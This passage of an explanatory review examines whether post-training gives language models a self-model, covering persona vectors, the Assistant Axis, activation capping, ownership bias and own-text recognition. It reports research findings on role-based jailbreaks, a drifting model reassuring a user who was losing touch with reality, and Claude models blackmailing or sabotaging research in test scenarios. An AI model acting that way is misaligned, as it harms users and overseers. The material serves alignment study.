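# Does post-training give language models a self-model that shapes their beliefs?

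## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer as a helpful assistant, refer to that assistant as "I", and will give a numerical confidence in an answer if a user asks. For most of its training, a model learns only to continue documents. It learns to answer as the assistant in a shorter, later phase called post-training, when developers train it to hold a conversation.

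Researchers disagree about what post-training does to a language model. It may only teach the model a way of talking, or it may also create a self-model, an internal representation that the model treats as standing for itself. A self-model could change how certain the model is of an answer, how firmly it holds to an answer it has already given, and how it judges its own work. The difference matters when a model is asked to check its own output. If a self-model makes it rate that output too highly, hiding who wrote the output should help. If training has simply rewarded confident talk, hiding the author will do little, and developers would have to change the rewards.

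### From text predictor to Assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which software splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token after n tokens of context. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. A model at this point is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since a document could do either.

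G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model never reads its own output during pretraining. Its predictions don't change the document, so pretraining creates no incentive to track the effects of its own words or to distinguish them from anyone else's. If a self-model exists, post-training is the natural place to look for its source.

Most companies don't publish the details of post-training, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of its Olmo 3 model family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This makes Olmo useful for experiments on when a trait appears. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then trained on long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days and post-training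 took about nine, including repeated runs.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses that it need not have written itself. For the smaller "Think" version of Olmo 3, two other models wrote the roughly 2.3 million worked answers, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Preference training comes next. Olmo's version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses about 200,000 pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In the final stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a score, such as one from a program that checks a mathematical result, determines which of them become more likely. In this recipe, only the RL stage trains the model on text it generated itself, called on-policy text. The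 Olmo team also applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, so researchers can investigate which stage a given trait needs.

Post-training presents its conversations in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. The markers matter because developers commonly train on one side of the conversation only. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of instruction tuning, describes the practice. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, counts only tokens after the assistant marker and before the next user marker:

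L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and mⱼ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's reply and 0 for all others. If a user asks for the capital of France and the reply is "Paris", the question is context and only "Paris" contributes to the loss. Developers exclude the prompt from the loss for ordinary engineering reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make a model memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

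When a base model trains on a novel or a forum thread, it learns to predict every speaker's words equally. In post-training, over millions of examples, it learns to produce only the words of the Assistant, the character it will play by default, and the other speakers' words serve only as context. G. and Lindsey describe this as breaking the symmetry between the Assistant and all other characters. They add that developers may select the Assistant's words for success at a task or for human approval, whereas pretraining optimizes only for likelihood. A persona is any character the model can speak as, including the Assistant.

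Comparing a model before and after post-training will miss whatever the base model had already learned from Assistant-like text. Some base models have been trained on a fair amount of it. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo's midtraining to prepare the model for later stages.

### A simulator and its characters

One influential account gives reasons to expect that a language model has no self. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 that a language model is a simulator, and Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea. In this account, the simulator is the network together with the sampling procedure. It produces characters, called "simulacra", that exist only while it runs, and it has no character of its own. It maintains a range of possible characters, weighted by how well each fits the text so far, rather than settling on one at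 the start of a conversation. The range narrows as the text continues.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because no object was fixed at the beginning. They explain a chatbot's use of "I" in a similar way. Training text is full of people who refer to themselves, hold opinions and fear death, so a model that continues such text will produce a speaker who does the same.

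Shanahan and colleagues said their argument was about base models. They said it was unclear how fine-tuning affected their metaphor, and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum "may start to break down".

Three researchers at the AI company Anthropic took up the case of post-trained models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the simulator picture largely survives post-training. Prediction requires a model to represent characters: to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, and David secretly wants the same job, the model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Post-training then refines one such character, the Assistant, and every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. The strictest version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning. With x for the prompt and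 y for the reply in the training data,

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) · P(persona)

so that personas likely to give that reply gain weight and the rest lose it. Marks and colleagues think this version somewhat too strong for the evidence. The looser idea still explains some odd results. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code go on to express a wish to harm people, presumably because a character who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts ask openly for insecure code, the broader malice does not appear.

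If the persona selection model also applies to confidence, a language model could become overconfident without being rewarded for confidence itself. When the training examples show an expert who replies promptly and rarely hesitates, the character who best fits them is a confident one.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona accounts for. On one extreme view, the network is an alien agent, called a "shoggoth" online, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. On the opposite view, the network resembles an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all the goal-directed behaviour belongs to the Assistant. An intermediate view is that the network includes a "router", a simple learned mechanism that picks which persona to run and may serve a goal that none of the personas has.

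Their observations are mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, with no chat markers, it continued with the formatting code of a data file, much as a base model might. This is evidence against an agent with stable aims behind the Assistant persona. In another test, the user promises to flip a coin and ask for a harmless sum about dice if it lands heads, or for help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off inside the user's turn, just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model put the odds near even across variants of the test. So the Assistant's preferences affected text in the user's turn. This complicates any experiment that treats the user's turn as neutral, since the Assistant may influence that text too.

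Even a complete persona account would not establish a self-model, because a model could represent the Assistant in great detail without taking the Assistant to be itself, as a novelist does with a character. G. and Lindsey propose that post-training moves the model from simulation to what they call enaction. The model comes to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions, which will become its future input. This can be tested, because a model that enacts the Assistant should respond differently to text it has just produced than to text from elsewhere. It should also settle early on what it is going to say.

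### What counts as a self-model and what counts as a belief

A self-model here means an internal representation that the model uses to stand for itself and that affects its outputs. This definition does not require consciousness. To establish that a model has one, researchers must show that the representation responds more strongly when the model speaks as the Assistant or processes its own text than it does for other speakers, and that altering the representation changes the outputs. Fluent use of "I" meets neither condition, because a base model continuing a diary also uses "I".

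Belief is harder, and philosophers disagree about it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two approaches. Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if attributing that belief predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also require an internal representation that has the right content and influences what the system does. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy and the chatbot later leaves peanuts out of a recipe. That behaviour can be enough for an interpretationist to say the chatbot believes the user is allergic, but a representationalist would also look for the internal state that carried the information forward.

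Both camps can use experiments based on a modest working definition: a model believes an answer to the extent that it assigns the answer high confidence, keeps to it under challenge, and internally represents it as true. These three measurements can give different results. It is also unclear whose belief they measure. Beckmann and Butlin consider several candidates, including the model as it runs in a single conversation and a persona that recurs across many. If a model plays a flat-earther and writes that the Earth is a disc, the character believes it in the interpretationist's sense, but the network may or may not internally represent the sentence as true.

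### Reading and changing internal states

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer, it computes an internal state for each token, a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the state at one position can draw on states at earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position. The chat markers sit between the user's text and the reply, so information can pass through them on its way to the answer. Laubrock cites work suggesting that much of what chat training adds to a model is concentrated at these markers.

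Many traits and concepts correspond to directions in this space. One common way to find such a direction is to average the states for texts that have a trait, average them for texts that lack it, and subtract. How strongly a new state h expresses the trait is then its position along the direction v, which is the projection (h · v) / ‖v‖. The same arithmetic allows an intervention. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction while the model runs,

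h′ = h + αv

and watch what happens to the output. A positive α pushes towards the trait, a negative one away from it. Lu and colleagues, for example, have reported a direction of this kind for the Assistant itself, the "Assistant Axis".

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal states. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, record the model's internal state h as it processes each one, and fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w · h + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high for true statements and low for false ones. They then test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it.

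Laubrock shows that probing a model and questioning it can give different results. In six base models and their post-trained versions, probes separated true statements from false ones, including negated statements, with scores at or near the maximum. Several of the base models still answered questions about these statements badly, and post-training corrected their answers. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, the probes again did well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. In both cases, much of the change was in how the model turned its representations into answers. A model's answers may therefore change after post-training while its representations stay much the same.

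A model doesn't necessarily use all the information a probe can read from it. G. and Lindsey could easily decode a model's own uncertainty from its internal states, yet steering along most of the representations they found barely changed the output. Evidence for a self-model therefore has to include an intervention that does change the output. It also needs a control, because strong enough steering in almost any direction will disrupt a model. A fall in confidence after steering means little if steering equally hard in a random direction also produces it.

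### Measuring confidence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0. A split of 90 to 10 between two tokens gives about 0.33 nats, and an even split gives 0.69. Low entropy means that the model puts most of its probability on one next token, though that token may be wrong. High entropy can result from different ways of phrasing the same answer. For example, a model may give nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris, but split it between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

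Confidence in an answer requires other measures, and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) use several in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. On multiple-choice questions, they record the probability of each option's letter. They also show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct, recording the probability of "true", or ask for its confidence as a percentage or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". These measures can give different results, because training may change the confidence a model states without changing its token probabilities to the same degree.

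A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that among the answers it holds with 70% confidence about 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sort answers into ten groups of equal width by confidence, 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compute

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m, N the number of all answers, acc the share of the group that is right and conf its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. That group has a gap of 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap there is zero, and the ECE over all 200 is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

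A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model above scores 0.21, where 0 is best. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it uses absolute differences. Showing that a model is overconfident requires looking at its raw confidence as well.

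### Four claims and a rival explanation

The idea that post-training gives models a self-model that shapes their beliefs bundles together four claims, and each could fail while others hold.

1. The Assistant has an internal representation distinct from those of other characters.
2. Post-training creates this representation, or ties the model to it.
3. The representation changes the model's confidence, commitment or preferences beyond what the question and the text warrant.
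4. Developers can alter these effects without altering the model's ability.

Steering and probes provide evidence about whether the representation exists. Finding its origin requires comparing base and post-trained models, ideally stage by stage. The persona selection model and a stronger view differ on this origin. If post-training selects a character the base model could already represent, the representation should exist before post-training, and post-training should then attach it to the model. Testing ability requires scores on unrelated tasks before and after the change, because a model could become more modest just by becoming less capable, which would not be an improvement.

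The direct-training explanation is a serious rival to the central claim, which concerns confidence, commitment and preference. It holds that training rewards confident or consistent answers, so the model produces more of them without using any representation of a self. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues review two mechanisms from 2025 that could produce this effect. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, the networks that score answers during some kinds of RL, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues point to "preference collapse", in which training towards preferred answers lowers the probability of alternatives that may also be right. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares versions of a Qwen model and finds that the pattern of confidence also depends on the training method. After SFT, correct reasoning shows higher confidence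 than incorrect reasoning for most of its length. After RL, the difference is weak early on and becomes sharp once the model has committed to a line of reasoning. These differences are what one would expect if each method affects confidence in its own way, but they do not rule out a self-model that the methods shape differently.

A simple experiment helps distinguish the explanations. The experimenter shows the model the same question and answer twice, with the answer once in the Assistant's turn and once in the user's turn, and asks each time how likely the answer is to be correct. The same share of answers is correct in both conditions, so if average confidence differs, it fails to match accuracy in at least one of them. If training has raised confidence generally, moving the answer to the user's turn should make no difference, but if the model favours what it takes to be its own, confidence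 should fall. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found such a fall, which they call ownership bias.

That result counts against the simplest form of direct training but is consistent with a modified form. Developers have trained the model only on the Assistant's turn, where the replies were mostly good. The model may therefore have learned a habit tied to a position in the template, treating text after the assistant marker as likely to be right. G. and Lindsey describe a similar possibility for entropy, in which training on the Assistant's lines makes the model more confident in them. Since unsurprising input already lowers entropy in base models, this effect could reinforce itself. Distinguishing such a habit from a self-model requires further manipulations.

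| Change made by the experimenter | If a self-model raises confidence | If training raised confidence everywhere | If training raised confidence in the Assistant's turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer moves from the Assistant's turn to the user's | Confidence falls | No change | Confidence falls |
| Equally predictable text by another model replaces the model's own, still in the Assistant's turn | Confidence falls, if the self-model includes recognition of its own text | No change | No change |
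| Steering weakens the representation of the Assistant while the markers stay in place | Confidence falls | No change | No change |

The condition of equal predictability in the middle row is hard to meet. Almost by definition, a model assigns higher probability to its own phrasing than to anyone else's, so its confidence may drop on foreign text because the text is less predictable rather than because someone else wrote it. Steering avoids this problem if the steering direction isolates the Assistant and does not also carry a general tone of assurance.

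The explanations can also be true together. Rewards for confident answers might build the self-model and make the model overconfident through that representation. In that case the rewards would explain the overconfidence, but steering the representation could still reduce it without changing the rewards.

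## How the Assistant is represented inside the model

If a model has a self-model, the natural candidate is its representation of the Assistant. Researchers look for that representation with persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice or flattery. Chen and colleagues introduced the method for post-trained models in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to base models.

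### Extracting a persona vector

Suppose the trait is evil, meaning a disposition to harm or manipulate people. The researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers questions under each. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five wordings of the prompt, which gave 100 answers per trait. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so for these models they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and asked, for example, what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers dropped answers that scored too low on either, because the average would otherwise include answers in which the trait never appeared.

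For each remaining answer, they record the model's internal state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The persona vector v is the average state over the answers with the trait minus the average state over those without it. The two sets of answers respond to similar questions, so most of what they share, such as topic and grammar, cancels out.

By projecting new internal states onto v, Chen and colleagues could detect that fine-tuning had shifted a model's character. For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the push to the model's own activations:

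h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of the internal state at that layer. With c = 0.5, the push is half as long as the state itself. This makes pushes comparable between an early version of a model and a late one, whose activations can differ greatly in size. The researchers then score answers to 20 fresh questions with and without the push, and they check the effect against random and shuffled directions.

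### The Assistant among other characters

A vector for evil or humour captures a single trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters to see where the Assistant stands among them. They used post-trained versions of Gemma 2 (27 billion weights), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The 275 roles included gamers, lawyers, oracles and hive minds. They used five system prompts per role (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and asked the same 240 questions under each, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked whether, in each answer, the tested model played the role fully, played it partly while still saying it was an AI, or ignored it. They averaged the full and partial performances separately, which gave between 377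 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

Lu and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered without a role, their average state was only 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1. On the other leading directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

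The researchers used this to define the Assistant Axis, which is the model's average state in its default mode minus its average state across all fully played roles. The axis points in much the same direction as the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean identical directions). Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lie towards the other.

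There is some reason for caution about the name, because the subtraction compares a model with no role to a model playing one, and so would also find a direction that meant only "not performing". The directions of persona space also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal states during ordinary chat. Most of the rest presumably reflects the conversation's topic.

Steering along the axis changes how a model describes itself. Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "Who are you?" in each role. Without steering, the models typically took on the job but still identified themselves as AI. After moderate steering away from the Assistant, Qwen in the role of an economist gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman identities, and Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones.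 Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

To test a push in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant, the researchers used jailbreaks that assign the model a character willing to answer harmful requests. These jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Pushing the models towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, mostly because they gave harmless answers on the same subject, while pushing them away raised it slightly. The two directions had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the results.

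### Drift and activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track models over whole conversations, with other language models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved steadily away from it, which the researchers call persona drift. In one conversation, Qwen had already drifted far from the Assistant end when the user mentioned that relatives were worried, and it assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

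Drift away from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely, but it doesn't fully determine them. When the researchers gave Qwen a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with compliance. But Qwen complied more often as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

The model's position on the axis also depends heavily on the user's latest message. The content of that message predicted where the model's reply would fall (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but it barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The latest message would probably matter less if the model kept a stable character throughout a conversation. This inference is uncertain, though, because the user wrote that message in response to everything said earlier.

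To limit drift, Lu and colleagues devised activation capping. At chosen layers, it changes the internal state only when the state falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position on the axis, where v is scaled to length 1. With a threshold of 5, the formula moves a state at 3 two units toward the Assistant and leaves a state at 7 unchanged. Ordinary steering would move both.

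The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which is about the Assistant's average position. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised individual scores slightly. Lu and colleagues had tried a range of settings and chosen among them using these same measures, so new tests might show a small drop in performance. The benchmarks also don't test whether capping changes how sure a model is of its answers.

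### Created or selected

The persona selection model predicts that most of the Assistant should exist before post-training begins. Lu and colleagues tested this by having the base version of Gemma read role-play answers written by the post-trained version, then repeating their analysis on the base model's internal states. The components were almost identical to those from the post-trained version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were processing the same text, which should produce similar patterns anyway.

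Their steering test is more informative. They took the axis from post-trained models, added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. When the openings called for a self-description, they listed more traits like "friendly" and "helpful". The axis therefore already represents something like a helpful human professional before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the link to being an AI comes later.

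To find when persona traits form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 stages of Olmo 3's pretraining. Usable vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, though humour barely emerged even by the end. The early vectors only roughly matched the late ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final direction, yet they still steered the post-trained model. Preference training (DPO) weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors but didn't remove the directions. Results were broadly similar in a second family of models, Apertus, except that evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version. Because the study concerns single traits, it shows that post-training can build on trait directions formed in pretraining, but not that the base model already contained a complete Assistant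 persona.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, deliberately put such a character there. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Each reflection followed a special marker for the assistant and commented on the document in light of a written constitution, often citing its articles. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining on 500 billion tokens, another was trained on the same reflections only in the last phase, and a third was never trained on them. All three then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the Assistant answered in the style of the reflections.

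On moral dilemmas that no training stage had targeted, the model with early reflections chose risky, misaligned options 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. At a smaller scale the difference was only about 4 points. The effect depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training ties the Assistant to the character planted earlier. When they replaced conversations in which the Assistant talked like that character with ordinary answers to the same prompts, the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. Using the same assistant marker in both phases made little difference.

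The researchers also removed every SFT conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its normal rate, while the model without reflections never cited it. This is good evidence for selection, since the Assistant showed a habit that only the planted character had learned. But the drop to 21% means that most of the habit depended on post-training.

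The experiments by Minder and colleagues don't establish their further conclusion that post-training cannot install values the model didn't learn in pretraining. The models were small, their post-training was supervised only, and they resisted jailbreaks just as well when the reflections came late.

### Traits borrowed from fictional people

Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which late training gave the Assistant new dispositions without any examples of the Assistant having them. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and begins to slip harmful suggestions into friendly advice. GPT-4.1 then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained on only the harmless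 stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of chats with rude users.

Preferences transferred too, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, the adviser's body language suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheets, while their advice stayed equally good. The researchers then offered the Assistant, this time a version of Kimi-K2.6, a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories in which the adviser seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% after stories in which the adviser seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. A smaller shift in the same direction appeared for logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

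The Assistant adopts more behavior from characters who resemble it, which *Story Imprinting* calls the affinity effect. In one experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The pattern reversed when a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive. The researchers also swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn.

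The same effect can reveal resemblances that nobody trained into the model. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, then filled in either an elite university or a less prestigious one. Everything else about the characters came from the same distribution. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirks of the characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of the other characters 21.7% of the time.

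The effect extended to moral opinions. The model gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time when the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random, and 21.1% when the elite characters argued for people alive today. A second test, in which the model chose between charities, gave less clear results. Training with randomly assigned universities already raised future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%, so most of the difference between conditions came from the stories in which elite characters favoured the present.

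The researchers point out that these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people in an office gives little evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, and pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a coherent persona who brings up bees when told not to edit a draft. They propose a simpler mechanism, in which the model learns that a certain behaviour follows a certain internal state, then repeats the behaviour whenever a chat produces a similar state. On this view, a helpful adviser in a story and the Assistant in a chat produce states similar enough that the model repeats in the chat what it learned from the story.

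The affinity effect also appeared in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents, so the stories' placement in the Assistant's own turn, where training might treat them as its words, cannot fully explain the transfer. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters influenced the Assistant no more strongly than stories about humans. If the model kept a separate representation of itself as an AI, stories about AIs should affect it most. All these stories were artificial, and in the base model the transfer became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with more typical pretraining text.

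### One character or many habits

If the Assistant is a single character, changing it in one setting should change it in others, and parts of it should remain when the model takes on a role. Neither has to happen if the Assistant is a set of habits tied to particular contexts.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined what remains of the Assistant during role-play. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each of a model's internal states into a few active "features" out of many thousands. Most of these features are easier to interpret than raw activations. In a small Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, they compared the default Assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories the model wrote.

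Much of the Assistant remained when the model played a role. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including the dog. A narrower feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in between 11% and 68% of samples, depending on the role. Both features were nearly absent in stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model adds a role on top of the Assistant but creates a story character separately.

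That conclusion may be premature. The model replies to a user in the Assistant and role-play settings but narrates in a story, so features for comforting or offering help could simply come from answering someone. The Gemma feature is harder to explain this way, although questions about who is speaking also come up more naturally in a conversation than in a story.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that mark what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks from inside a character. One was active in every story and in nearly all samples for the janitor, robot and dog, but in only 4.3% of Assistant samples. In ordinary chats, it was more common when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and the replies sometimes included stage directions. This fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw with distressed users. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed both features,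 the model stopped speaking as the character and wrote like an assistant trying to portray it. They found no feature that produces only the Assistant's manner of speech. That manner appears when immersion is off, which again suggests that being "Assistant-like" may partly mean not performing.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how far training carries over from one setting to another, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4. This model sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

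A very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the Assistant gives advice, worked at least as well. Training on 3 million tokens of this material matched the results of training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best on a separate, broader audit. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though they looked nothing like the test.

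A single character would explain this kind of transfer, but so would a general grasp of ethics, because advising someone against blackmail and refraining from it rely on the same judgement. A model could apply that judgement in both places without any representation of itself. Another of their findings points to a character, and to its limits. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then partly detaches from the character that safety training shaped and falls back on expectations about AIs that it learned in pretraining, many of them probably from science fiction.

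Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic about the same company's work, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues report the same kind of failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. These results are compatible with the earlier, more optimistic account, because the Assistant seems to be only as unified as training makes it. Training on examples of good behaviour in one setting tends to produce a habit, while training on the reasons for the behaviour, or on a description of the whole character, generalises more widely.

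### From Assistant-like to self

The Assistant Axis meets the two conditions for a self-model if they are read loosely. Its value is higher when the model speaks as the Assistant than when it plays most other characters, and changing that value changes what the model says about itself.

But human consultants and reviewers also score high, and in a base model the same direction brings out therapists. A high value may therefore indicate any calm professional rather than the Assistant specifically. Danilov and colleagues found signs that manner and identity are separable inside the model. The English teacher was the role closest to the Assistant in tone and subject, but the features tied to the Assistant's nature and habits were strongest in the robot. A single axis combines manner and identity, and Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that one straight direction can capture the whole persona.

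This blending matters for questions of belief because, if pushing a model away from the Assistant made it less sure of its answers, the cause might only be the loss of a measured, expert tone. A model would show better evidence of a self if it responded differently to its own text than to equally Assistant-like text from another system.

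## How a model recognises its own text

G. and Lindsey tested for such a difference by having post-trained models read one another's answers. Five models, including Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama then read all the answers in three formats: in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and as plain text without a chat template. The researchers recorded the entropy of Llama's next-token prediction at each token. They didn't ask Llama who had written each answer, so the test measures implicit recognition, which appears in a model's predictions rather than in an explicit judgment.

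Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and it was lower still when they appeared in the Assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all of these answers, whoever had written them. To check whether Llama's answers were just more predictable than the other models' answers, the researchers had all five models read the whole set in the Assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text.

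G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is three to four times lower on text it generated than on text from elsewhere. The gap depends heavily on what the other text is. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but these differ in format and subject as well as author. In a stricter comparison, where all the text answered the same questions, models of about 70 billion weights had an advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats on their own text. Models of about 2 billion weights showed no clear advantage, so the three-to-fourfold difference doesn't hold at every size in this comparison.

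### When the effect appears in training

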